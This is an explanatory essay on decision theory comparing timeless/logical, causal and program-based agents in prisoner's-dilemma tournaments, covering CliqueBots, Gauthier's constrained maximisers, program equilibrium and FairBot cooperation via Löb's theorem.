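In this thought experiment, Omega, an all-powerful game-master, picks three agents at random from a large population and wipes their memories. It shows each agent the others' source code and privately asks whether it cooperates or defects. Defecting earns an agent 2 children, while cooperating earns it none but gives 3 children to each of the other two. Children follow the same decision theory as their parent. Omega then adds the children, but not the parents, to the population and draws again. Each agent wants as many children of its own as possible and doesn't care about anyone else's, including those of agents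 like itself.

The population consists of timeless agents and DefectBots, which always defect, as CDT agents would here. A timeless agent drawn with two DefectBots gets 2 children by defecting and none by cooperating, so it defects. With one other timeless agent and one DefectBot, it gets 3 children if both timeless agents cooperate and 2 if both defect, so it cooperates. With two other timeless agents, it gets 6 children if all three cooperate and 2 if all three defect, so it cooperates again.

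| Agents drawn | Children per timeless agent | Children per DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Three timeless | 6 | – |
| Two timeless, one DefectBot | 3 | 8 |
| One timeless, two DefectBots | 2 | 2 |
| Three DefectBots | – | 2 |

The DefectBot in a trio with two timeless agents gets 8 children, more than a timeless agent can get in a trio of its own kind. The timeless agents know it is a DefectBot, but each has to play the same move against both opponents, so they can't cooperate with each other without also cooperating with the DefectBot.

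To find where the population settles, imagine one open place in a trio and let q be the share of timeless agents in the population. If both of the other players are timeless, which happens with probability q², a DefectBot in the open place gets 8 children and a timeless agent gets 6. If exactly one of the others is timeless, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), a timeless agent gets 3. A DefectBot there gets only 2, because the timeless player has no partner and defects. If neither is timeless, both kinds get 2. The two kinds do equally well when the timeless agent's advantage in one case offsets its disadvantage in the other:

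$$2q(1-q)\times 1 = q^2 \times 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Whichever type is in the minority, timeless agents or DefectBots, has more children per agent, so the population moves towards an even split. Timeless agents can recover when they are rare because they cooperate when they find a partner and defect when they don't. In the anonymous two-player pool, LDT agents don't recover once they fall below one half.

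When introducing the puzzle, orthonormal remarked that the timeless agents reproduce at less than 30 percent of the rate they would without DefectBots. In the worked solutions of the *Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key*, each draw of three agents produces an average of 5.25 timeless children when the population is evenly split, and 18 when it is all timeless. The first figure is about 29 percent of the second, but this exaggerates how badly each timeless agent does, because on average only half of the agents drawn from the evenly split population are timeless. Each timeless agent averages 3.5 children in that population, about 58 percent of the 6 it would have in the all-timeless one.

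Different payoffs can make the split much worse. Suppose that defecting gives an agent 200 children and cooperating gives 201 to each of the others. A timeless agent with one timeless partner still cooperates, because 201 is more than 200. Compared with a DefectBot in the same place, it gains 1 child when exactly one of the others is timeless, and it loses 200 when both are (402 children instead of 602). The balance is now

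$$2q(1-q)\times 1 = q^2 \times 200 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1-q}{q} = 100$$

so DefectBots outnumber timeless agents by 100 to 1. The average agent then has barely more than 200 children, when it could have had 402 in a population of timeless agents. The timeless agents end up in this position because they keep accepting one extra child for themselves in trios where doing so gives the DefectBot another 402.

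### Why CliqueBots win

CliqueBots avoid that bargain. In the three-player game, a CliqueBot cooperates only if both of the other players are CliqueBots. With y as the share of timeless agents in the population and z as the share of CliqueBots, the expected number of children for each agent is

$$\text{DefectBot: } 2 + 6y^2 \qquad \text{timeless agent: } 2 + 2y + 2y^2 \qquad \text{CliqueBot: } 2 + 6y^2 + 4z^2$$

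A CliqueBot does everything a DefectBot does, including taking 8 children from a pair of timeless agents, and it also gets 6 children when it meets two of its own kind. It therefore always outgrows a DefectBot. The advantage is tiny at first because a rare CliqueBot almost never meets two others. When CliqueBots make up 1 percent of the population, the advantage is 0.0004 children per agent.

A CliqueBot also has more children than a timeless agent whenever there are no DefectBots. With all three kinds present, the timeless agents can lead for a while. When they make up a quarter of the population and nearly everyone else is a DefectBot, they have about 2.6 children each and the CliqueBots about 2.4. The *Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key* explains that the timeless agents gain on the DefectBots until the mix no longer favours them over the CliqueBots, and the CliqueBots eventually take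 over. Each CliqueBot then has 6 children, while a lone timeless agent among them would have 2.

CliqueBots don't always win, though. One reader pointed out that no strategy can win in every population, as two rival kinds of CliqueBot show when each cooperates only with its own kind. Whichever kind starts with a large enough majority will shut out everyone else. CliqueBots also miss chances to cooperate with agents that would have cooperated in return. For example, a timeless agent cooperates when it is grouped with another timeless agent and a bot that always cooperates, and it gets 6 children. In the equivalent trio, a CliqueBot defects, as does its partner, and it gets 5. In a follow-up post, *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, orthonormal acknowledged that defecting against every other decision theory lowers CliqueBots' scores in more mixed populations.

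### What the timeless agents were trying to do

The puzzle ended with the question of why timeless agents lose when the set-up looks fair to them. The intended answer was that each agent wanted as many children of its own as possible, while readers judged the agents by each kind's long-run share of the population, which none of them cared about. Cooperating with one timeless partner gave an agent 3 children instead of 2.

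Timeless agents that cared about distant descendants would have a reason to cooperate only when all three players were timeless. At an even split, they would average 3 children each in the present round instead of 3.5, but the DefectBots would have only 2 each. As the DefectBots dwindled away over later rounds, the timeless agents' average would approach 6. The *Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key* concludes that the puzzle handicapped the timeless agents by giving them shortsighted goals. If Omega handed out something the agents valued for its own sake, instead of children who would go on to play, there would be no later generations to consider, and the shortsighted choice would also be the best one in the long run.

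One reader thought that shortsightedness was only part of the answer. An agent could look many generations ahead, aim for as many descendants as possible, and still end up in a minority if the outcome that gave it the most descendants gave another kind of agent even more. It would then lose on population share despite achieving its goal. In this game, though, farsighted agents and agents that cared about share would act alike.

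Another reader, Douglas Knight, found a flaw in the calculation. Omega draws three agents at a time and returns their children to the population before the next draw, so an agent still waiting for its turn may meet the children of earlier players. The way timeless agents treat DefectBots therefore affects which opponents later timeless agents are likely to meet, even if those later agents care only about their own children. To decide whether to cooperate with one timeless partner and one DefectBot, an agent has to work out how the whole population will change. Knight guessed that cooperating was probably still right for an agent that valued each child equally, but said that the simple comparison of 3 with 2 didn't prove it. The post's author, orthonormal, conceded the point but doubted that timeless agents in the earliest rounds would reason this way, since timeless decision theory also refuses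 to pay in counterfactual mugging.

The resolution explains why a good choice for each agent can lead to a bad outcome for its kind. It doesn't answer the original complaint about the scores, because the CDT agent in the tournament still gets more of what the LDT agents are trying to get. The same is true within a single draw of the three-player game, where two timeless agents who want children have 3 each, while the DefectBot they meet has 8.

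## What changes when agents can recognise each other

In the 99-to-1 tournament, the LDT agents cooperate with the CDT agent because they can't tell it apart from other LDT agents. Suppose every player now wears a badge that truthfully shows its decision theory, and the pool, the payoffs and the one-shot games stay the same.

An LDT agent can now choose a different move for each kind of opponent. It cooperates with other LDT agents, as it would with a twin, and defects against the CDT agent.

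| | Anonymous | Types visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Each LDT agent** | 98 × 2 + 0 = 196 | 98 × 2 + 1 = 197 |
| **The CDT agent** | 99 × 3 = 297 | 99 × 1 = 99 |
| **All 100 agents together** | 19,701 | 19,602 |

The CDT agent drops from 101 points ahead of each LDT agent to 98 points behind. Its own losses account for 198 points of this 199-point swing, because it now gets 1 point instead of 3 in each of its 99 games. Each LDT agent gains only 1 point. The pool's total score falls slightly, since a game between an LDT agent and the CDT agent now produces 2 points in total instead of 3.

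The result is much the same in Yudkowsky's repaired game, where 98 LDT agents face whoever takes the open place. With badges, a CDT agent in that place scores 98 and an LDT agent scores 196.

### How good the recognition has to be

Real opponents don't wear badges, but they may give themselves away some of the time. Suppose an LDT agent spots a CDT opponent with probability d and never mistakes another LDT agent for one. It defects when it spots a CDT opponent and otherwise cooperates. In the 99-to-1 pool, the expected scores are

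$$\text{LDT agent: } 98 \times 2 + d = 196 + d \qquad\qquad \text{CDT agent: } 99(3 - 2d) = 297 - 198d$$

and they are equal when

$$d = \frac{101}{199} \approx 0.51$$

The break-even value is the original gap of 101 points divided by the 199-point swing caused by full visibility. The CDT agent keeps its lead only if it goes unrecognised in at least about half of its games. In the repaired game, where both agents face the same 98 opponents, the break-even value is exactly one half.

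In a large pool with a share p of LDT agents, an LDT agent averages 2p + d(1 − p) and a CDT agent averages 1 + 2p − 2pd. They break even at

$$d = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

so LDT agents need better recognition when they are rarer. Without any recognition, a CDT agent leads by 1 point per game. When an LDT agent spots a CDT opponent, it saves itself 1 point and costs its opponent 2. The saving of 1 comes up in the games that LDT agents play against CDT agents, and the cost of 2 comes up in the games that CDT agents play against LDT agents. If LDT agents are rare, CDT agents mostly play each other and seldom meet anyone who would have cooperated with them, so they lose the 2 points less often.

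Recognition also makes LDT agents willing to cooperate in pools where they would otherwise all defect. An LDT agent that hasn't identified its opponent as a CDT agent gains 1 point by cooperating if the opponent is an LDT agent, and loses 1 if it is an undetected CDT agent, so it cooperates when p > (1 − p)(1 − d).

| Share of LDT agents | Recognition needed before LDT agents cooperate | Recognition needed before they outscore CDT agents |
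|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 50% | anything above 0 | 0.67 |
| 75% | none | 0.57 |
| 99% | none | 0.50 |

If agents with higher scores multiply, recognition creates a tipping point. At d = 0.8, LDT agents that start above 25 percent of the population outscore the CDT agents and eventually replace them. If they start somewhat below 25 percent, they keep cooperating with each other while their share shrinks to one sixth, at which point they stop cooperating and everyone defects. In the anonymous pool, the CDT agents' share grows whenever LDT agents cooperate.

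These figures depend heavily on the assumption that LDT agents never misread each other. Suppose that an LDT agent wrongly takes another LDT agent for a CDT agent with probability f, independently in each direction. A false alarm gains the agent that makes it 1 point and costs the other agent 2. Since all LDT agents make these mistakes equally often, each loses f points per game on average. In the 99-to-1 pool, an LDT agent that acts on its suspicions expects

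$$98(2-f) + d$$

which is more than the 196 it gets by ignoring them only if 98f < d. Even if the LDT agents always spotted the CDT agent, a false-alarm rate above about 1 percent would make it better for them to cooperate with everyone. The CDT agent would then score 297 again, despite being easy to spot. The LDT agents have so little use for recognition here because a single CDT agent costs each of them only 1 point. In an evenly split large pool, acting on suspicion pays whenever LDT agents are more likely to suspect a CDT agent than one another.

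### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier had similarly compared two dispositions that a self-interested person might have. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves it best given what the others do, so it defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it believes are disposed to cooperate in return, and otherwise defects.

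In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealings with people who share it. Second, once someone has acquired the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

Gauthier had to address an argument that straightforward maximisers would do better, since they can exploit cooperators and are never exploited themselves. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) describes this as a competition between two arguments about transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. The argument for straightforward maximisation goes wrong if it holds the others' moves fixed while the agent's disposition varies, because transparent agents respond to the disposition they see. Two transparent constrained maximisers get 2 each, and any other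 pair gets 1 each. These are also the scores per game when LDT and CDT agents wear badges.

People aren't transparent, but they are often readable enough to be what Gauthier called translucent. In his model, two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability m, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one with probability e, and otherwise both defect. If p is the share of constrained maximisers in the population, his condition for them to do better is

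$$\frac{m}{e} > \frac{T-P}{R-P} + \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{P-S}{R-P}$$

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1 + 1/p. In an evenly split population, constrained maximisers must therefore be more than three times as likely to cooperate when they meet each other as to be exploited when they meet a straightforward maximiser. If they make up a tenth of the population, the ratio must exceed 11.

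LDT agents that never misread each other have m = 1 and e = 1 − d. Putting these values into Gauthier's condition gives d > 1/(1 + p), the same threshold as before. But LDT agents and constrained maximisers cooperate for different reasons. A constrained maximiser passes up the act with the best effects because it has a disposition that benefits it overall. An LDT agent doesn't think it is passing up a better act, because it expects its opponent to defect if it defects.

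Critics often object that Gauthier contradicts the logic of game theory. Sugden cites Ken Binmore as one of them in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. Some theorists define payoffs so that they already reflect what a player would choose in the game. Under that definition, a rational player who cooperates must have higher payoffs for cooperating, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

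Sugden replies that payoffs can instead record what people would choose when no other rational agent is involved. A player who would pick the outcome worth 3 over the outcome worth 2, if simply offered both, has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. This definition leaves open what that player should do when the outcome also depends on another rational player. This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction, and it works equally well for LDT. It doesn't show that cooperating is rational, though, and Sugden claims only that Gauthier's view has a legitimate place in game theory.

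In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refined Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation. He also argued that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to one actor entering a population that follows fixed rules, because nobody can take p as given if everyone is choosing a disposition at once. This objection is weaker in the tournament, where the other 99 entrants have fixed ways of deciding.

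### Programs that match each other's text

Gauthier's agents respond to each other's dispositions, which can lead to circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one transparent player who tries to copy the other's move while the other tries to do the opposite. No pair of moves lets both succeed. If both try to copy, they can succeed by both cooperating or both defecting, and nothing determines which they do.

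Computer programs can make such conditional strategies precise, because a program is a set of instructions that another program can read. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then outputs a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by being the only one to submit a different program. For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, he proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

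If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the opponent's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by changing alone. A causal decision theorist who expects the other player to submit this program has reason to submit it too, because the choice of program causally determines the opponent's move. In the dilemma against a twin in a separate room, by contrast, a player's choice has no effect on the twin's.

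However, reading code doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing or randomising their moves, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. In one equilibrium, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 60 percent of the time, for average scores of 1.2 and 2.4. If the first player's program departs from this arrangement, the second player's program defects.

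Tennenholtz's program is a CliqueBot, the kind of program that eventually took over in orthonormal's three-player game. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy, without changing how it works, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. CliqueBots written by 100 different programmers could easily all defect against one another and end up with 99 points each.

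### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues looked for programs that could cooperate without being copies of each other. Two programs can't do this by simply simulating each other, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs as statements about numbers. As long as the axioms don't prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

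It is much less obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem answers this question. With □φ meaning "there is a proof of φ", the theorem is that if the axioms prove □φ → φ (if φ has a proof, then φ is true), they also prove φ. For two FairBots written by different people, we can write A for "the first cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first".

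1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B.
3. Together, these give □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove A ∧ B.

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate and each scores 2. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. The programs cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. If each program instead defected only on finding a proof that the other would defect, the same four steps would prove that both defect.

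The argument depends on what the programs do rather than how they are written, so FairBots in different programming languages can cooperate. Unlike the LDT agents in the anonymous tournament, FairBots don't need to assume that similar reasoners will make similar choices, because each can prove what its opponent will do. They can do this only because they can read each other's code.

FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson's programmed version of Gauthier's constrained maximisers has the same weakness. Danielson preferred reciprocal cooperation, a strategy that defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues get a similar result with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with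 it and would defect against DefectBot.

For the proof about DefectBot, PrudentBot has to add to its axioms the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot, for example, requires showing that no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Without the extra assumption, PrudentBot couldn't even cooperate with itself.

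PrudentBots cooperate with each other and with FairBots, and both defect against DefectBot. In a round robin between one DefectBot and any mixture of 99 FairBots and PrudentBots, each of the 99 would score 197 and DefectBot would score 99, as in the tournament with badges.

An actual program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but it can check all proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots limited in this way still cooperate if the limit is high enough, because versions of Löb's theorem hold for proofs of bounded length. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine. The mathematics is therefore very unlikely to be wrong, but the check doesn't show whether actual agents could meet the theorem's conditions. Barasz and colleagues asked whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in one-shot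 dilemmas and answered "no, not yet". They called the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and noted that the computations might take impossibly long.

Simulation can work with a little randomness. A program that Caspar Oesterheld described in 2019 cooperates with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent's reply to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so each of the others does too. Against DefectBot, the program scores only 0.05 points less per game on average than it would by defecting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends the method to a much wider range of equilibria, but proves that simulation can't produce every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of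 random numbers.

### A tournament with open source code

In 2012, orthonormal used a tournament between programs to compare decision theories in *Decision Theories*, a series of LessWrong posts subtitled "A Semi-Formal Analysis". The entrants are programmers who each submit one program without knowing which games it will play. The rules are as follows:

- Programs meet one-on-one and choose their moves separately. They may randomise.
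- Each programmer's payoff depends only on the two programs' outputs.
- Both programs can read each other's source code and the code of the game.
- Programs keep no memories between rounds and can't rewrite themselves.
- The field may include test programs, such as one that always cooperates or a predictor from Newcomb's problem.
- It may also include exact copies of an entrant's program. The programmer wins nothing from the copies' scores, and the program can't tell whether it is the original.
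- There are plenty of prizes, so programmers should aim for the highest expected score and not worry about beating anyone.

The goal is the same as in Dai's example, and the ban on memories likewise makes each game one-shot. The big difference is that the source code is open, so the CDT agent is no longer anonymous.

A program can still choose badly after reading all the source code. The first program that orthonormal considered assumes each of its possible outputs in turn, tries to deduce the payoff, and picks the output with the highest payoff. Suppose it can output *a* for $1 or *b* for $10. If it first proves that it will output *a*, it can then prove "if I output *b*, I get $0", because ordinary logic counts an if-then statement as true when its first half is false. It therefore picks *a*, which makes the original proof correct. Slepnev showed that someone could rig the proof search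 to produce this sort of mistake. A program that reasons this way might defect against its own copy. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about an algorithm's other possible outputs, and this problem therefore applies to open-source games too.

One reader objected that programs with access to each other's code are playing a similar-looking "Prisoners' Meta-Dilemma" rather than the prisoner's dilemma, because the way a player decides ought to lie outside the game. The objection has some merit. In Tennenholtz's version, the players choose programs, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of that larger game but not of the ordinary one-shot dilemma. An LDT agent's win with open source code therefore can't offset the CDT agent's win in the anonymous tournament, but it does show that the CDT agent's win depends on what the players can see.

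### Whether the CDT agent wins by hiding

This dependence was behind the dispute over trickery in the comments on Wei Dai's 2023 post. The critic at first expected players to defect against LDT agents whose moves they couldn't predict. On reflection, the critic read the example as being about agents with known code, one of which had silently changed into a CDT agent. Dai replied that all the agents know the odds.

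The critic and Dai turned out to have been picturing different games. The critic had assumed that the LDT agents cooperated because they knew each other's source code, but in Dai's example they cooperate because they are alike. Once this was clear, the critic dropped the idea of deception but still argued that slipping a different agent into a group without anyone singling it out is an advantage, and isn't a problem with LDT as such.

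The critic is right that the CDT agent depends on going unrecognised, since it scores 198 points more when it is anonymous. But this doesn't remove Dai's worry, because an anonymous CDT agent still has no reason to become more like the others.

The LDT agents have little reason to end the anonymity. Suppose every player could publish its code before the tournament for a fee. If all 99 LDT agents did so, they could identify the CDT agent even if it published nothing. But each LDT agent would gain only 1 point from this over the whole tournament, or about 0.01 per game. If the fee were more than 1 point, they would do better to leave the CDT agent unidentified and let it score 297.

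## Whether the causal agent wins because it reasons causally

The CDT agent in the anonymous tournament differs from the LDT agents because it reasons causally and because its move isn't correlated with theirs. Since these differences occur together, the scores can't show which of them earns the CDT agent its extra points.

### LDT-Prime

Yudkowsky separates them with a thought experiment. In his repaired game, where 98 LDT agents face whoever takes the open place, he puts in an agent called LDT-Prime. It chooses in the logical way, but its algorithm is slightly different, so it no longer sees itself as moving in lockstep with the others. The argument then runs as follows:

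1. An agent can reason logically and still be uncorrelated with the 98 LDT agents.
2. Such an agent would defect. The others' moves don't depend on its output, so it compares 98 × 2 = 196 for cooperating with 98 × 3 = 294 for defecting, and gets the same 294 as the CDT agent.
3. It would still beat the CDT agent against an exact copy of itself, and in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor models LDT-Prime's own algorithm.
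4. So the particulars of CDT's algorithm are not what gave the CDT agent its advantage.

Most of the dispute is over step 1. Step 2 only applies the usual LDT rule that an agent should defect when its opponent's move doesn't depend on the agent's own algorithm, and step 3 repeats results that both camps accept.

If the 98 opponents instead each predicted the newcomer's move perfectly and copied it, a CDT agent would defect and score 98, while an LDT agent would cooperate and score 196.

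| | Opponents cooperate regardless | Opponents match the agent's move |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reasons causally** | 294 | 98 |
| **Agent reasons logically** | 294 | 196 |

Yudkowsky's game compares the CDT agent's 294 in the left column with the LDT agent's 196 in the right column. Within the left column, the way an agent reasons makes no difference, and within the right column, the logical agent does better. (A causal decision theorist would add that the CDT agent on 98 made the best of the moves it faced, since cooperating against 98 defectors would have earned it nothing.)

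Wei Dai's account of the example fits this diagnosis. In a 2023 comment on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post by cousin_it, he answered a reader who had asked in 2010 why the problem wasn't already resolved. He described a group of logical agents, one of which has mutated into a CDT agent, and warned that the mutant should be careful not to become "accidentally correlated" with the rest. He still considered the problem open and reported that Yudkowsky had come to think it might be a real issue.

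Even if every step of the argument holds, it explains the CDT agent's lead but does not remove it. An ordinary LDT agent in the open place still scores 196.

### A piece of cardboard marked "D"

Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2009, while discussing Dai's three-player game. He complained that Dai was turning the game into a prisoner's dilemma in which a timeless agent has some chance of facing a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If that chance is low enough, the timeless agents may well keep cooperating, and the cardboard will sometimes outscore them. He didn't think this made the cardboard smarter or more rational than the agents.

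The cardboard would score 294 in the open place, the same as the CDT agent and LDT-Prime. It has no beliefs and doesn't calculate what its move will cause, so the 294 points can't come from the quality of anyone's reasoning.

Yudkowsky was wary of pressing this argument too far, because it also works against his own side. A piece of cardboard with "only take box B" written on it, where B is the opaque box, does better in Newcomb's problem than a CDT agent. If success without thought proves nothing in the tournament, a causal decision theorist can say the same about the one-boxers' million.

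He answered this problem by asking who writes the card. If nobody wrote the card with the problem in mind, it goes "logically first", meaning that other agents must take its move as given, while its move doesn't depend on theirs. The drawback is that such a card can't adapt to anything more complicated. Two "D" cards score 1 each against each other, and neither is any use in Newcomb's problem. He thought that a true CDT agent also goes logically first, and loses in Newcomb's problem as a result. But if someone picks the "D" card because they expect the timeless agents to cooperate, they have reasoned about how those agents will respond, so it is doubtful that the card's move really came first.

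This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a range of problems to show that LDT-Prime reasons better than the card, because the two are equal in the tournament alone.

### How much correlation it takes

LDT-Prime's correlation with the others is zero and an ordinary LDT agent's is complete, so it is worth working out what happens in between. Suppose an agent has n opponents. If it defects, k of them defect with it, and the other n − k cooperate whatever it does. If it cooperates, they all cooperate. Its options are worth

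$$\text{cooperate: } nR = 2n \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } kP + (n-k)T = 3n - 2k$$

so defecting pays when

$$k < \frac{n(T-R)}{T-P} = \frac{n}{2}$$

Against 98 opponents, cooperating always earns 196 points. Defecting earns 294 if no opponent's choice changes with the agent's, and 2 points less for each opponent whose choice does. With 48 such opponents defecting earns 198, with 49 it earns 196, and with all 98 it earns 98. LDT-Prime would therefore do better to defect even if up to 48 of the other entrants shared its algorithm.

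An agent may also be unsure which opponents will make the same move it does, whichever move it chooses. If each opponent has the same chance of doing so, and otherwise makes a move that doesn't depend on the agent's, defecting gives the higher expected score when that chance is below one half.

The word "slightly" in Yudkowsky's description of LDT-Prime now looks like a strong claim. For defection to score higher, the small change to the algorithm has to lower the chance that an opponent moves with LDT-Prime from 1 to below one half. With payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, that chance would have to fall below 1/100. A single opponent moving with LDT-Prime would then make cooperation better, because LDT-Prime would earn 9,800 points by cooperating and 9,798 by defecting.

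### Why small groups can't all defect

In the same 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky suggested that belonging to a small group whose members' decisions correlate with each other, but not with everyone else's, might help an agent get away with defection. But he added that if all small groups reason this way, they form one large correlated group.

Suppose the 99 entrants are all logical agents, in three groups of 33 that run three unrelated algorithms. Each agent makes the same move as the 32 opponents that share its algorithm, and the other 66 choose independently of it. Since 32 is less than half of 98, every group scores higher by defecting.

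| Groups that defect | Score of each defector | Score of each cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 196 |
| One | 230 | 130 |
| Two | 164 | 64 |
| All three | 98 | – |

A group's members each gain 34 points by switching to defection, whatever the other two groups do. But if all three groups switch, everyone's score drops from 196 to 98. The groups are therefore playing a three-player prisoner's dilemma.

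Yudkowsky's remark may also apply to the three groups together. If all three arrive at "defect" by the calculation just given, their choices may not be independent. If they aren't, each agent has 98 opponents that move with it instead of 32, and should cooperate. But this holds only if agents with different algorithms can be correlated through the argument they share. If the three algorithms are independent, the logical agents still score only 98 points each.

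Logical agents split into groups of unequal size can reproduce the original tournament's result without a causal agent. If the 99 logical agents are split into groups of 66 and 33, each member of the larger group has 65 opponents whose choices match its own, well over half, so it cooperates. Members of the smaller group defect. They would take one box in Newcomb's problem, yet they score 230 each, while members of the majority score 130. This supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis better than a lone LDT-Prime does, because it shows that any uncorrelated minority can exploit the majority.

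Yudkowsky also saw that an agent can't leave a large group by deciding to. If it randomizes its move to differ from the others, they will reach the same decision and randomize too. If all 99 agents tossed separate coins, they would average 1.5 points a game, or 147 in all, compared with 196 if they all cooperated. LDT-Prime's independence must therefore come from how it came about. Yudkowsky wondered whether "uncorrelation" might be a nonrenewable resource, which agents could lose but not make.

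### Wei Dai's reply

A commenter on Dai's 2023 post made much the same argument as Yudkowsky. The commenter suggested that if several updateless agents had identical source code, another updateless agent with slightly different code might defect. The CDT agent would then have an advantage because it can decide differently from the rest of the population, not because it uses CDT.

Dai answered that, on the contrary, the general hope is that differences in code, even large ones, won't make updateless agents defect against each other, as long as they all use updateless decision theory or something close to it. Otherwise the claim that such agents cooperate in one-shot dilemmas would be false or of little practical use, since there is no reason to expect them all to have exactly the same code.

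This puts the defender of LDT in a dilemma. Suppose the hope is correct and correlation survives differences in code. LDT-Prime is then correlated with the other 98 agents, so it cooperates and scores 196 like any other LDT agent, and Step 1 of Yudkowsky's argument fails for such agents. Being uncorrelated would still explain the CDT agent's 294, as the cardboard shows, but no logical agent could have that advantage. Reasoning causally would be one way to avoid the correlation that all logical agents share, and an agent that avoided it would score 98 more points in this pool. But LDT would then deliver what its proponents promise, since 99 LDT agents written by 99 different programmers would cooperate in the original tournament and score 196 each.

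If small differences do break the correlation, the argument works and LDT-Prime can defect and score 294. But so can any other agent whose code is a little unusual. If all 99 LDT agents come from different programmers, none has an opponent whose choice is correlated with its own, so they all defect and tie with the CDT agent at 99. Dai's counterexample then no longer applies, and each LDT agent scores 97 points fewer than it would have if the correlation had held. An LDT agent would keep its advantage against exact copies and against predictors that model it specifically, but it would behave just like a CDT agent against everyone else.

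A defender can avoid choosing outright, because Yudkowsky needs only one uncorrelated logical agent. Perhaps most LDT agents are correlated with one another and a few with odd histories aren't. That seems consistent, and it fits the threshold, which requires only correlation above one half within the main group and below one half with the outsider. But it still concedes something, because LDT-Prime is by construction a logical agent that defects against other logical agents and takes 3 points from each. The more easily such agents arise, the less one can rely on LDT agents to cooperate with each other. When Dai described the general hope, one reader replied that one might hope it was true but that they weren't sure.

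### How fragile the correlation is

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, argues in detail that the correlation breaks easily. No real agent can carry out an ideal decision theory in full. Real agents estimate expected values from samples, use rules of thumb for problems too large to solve, and run out of computing time. Two agents trying to follow the same ideal will almost certainly approximate it in different ways.

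In the diagrams that functional decision theory uses, these two approximations are separate nodes, both downstream of a node for the ideal theory but neither downstream of the other. An agent that imagines changing the output of its own approximation therefore imagines its own act changing but not the other agent's. The ordinary dominance argument then applies, and both agents defect.

The post contrasts this with an evidential version of the theory, in which the agent considers what it should expect on learning that its algorithm outputs "cooperate". Suppose each approximation gives the ideal theory's answer with probability 0.9, with independent errors, and the agent starts with even odds on what that answer is. Its own output is then evidence about the ideal answer, and so about what the other agent will do. The two agents match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. By the formula for a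 probable match, cooperating is worth 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 and defecting 3 − 1.64 = 1.36, so the evidential agent cooperates. It would do so whenever each approximation was right more than about 85 percent of the time. If the two nodes stay separate, the causal version still defects at 90 percent, and would even at 99 percent.

The evidential version loses its case for cooperating if the agent already knows what the ideal theory recommends, because its own output then gives it no further evidence about its opponent. Agents that developed from different starting principles, instead of approximating a common ideal, also might not be correlated enough. In Troll Bridge, a logical analogue of the smoking lesion, the causal version is usually thought to give the right answer, though the post describes the implications as unclear.

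One objection is that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. The post accepts that this is possible but argues that there are too many ways to approximate a theory for it to be likely enough to matter. How likely it must be depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the probability must exceed 1/2, which does seem hopeless for strangers, but with payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, it only has to exceed 1/100.

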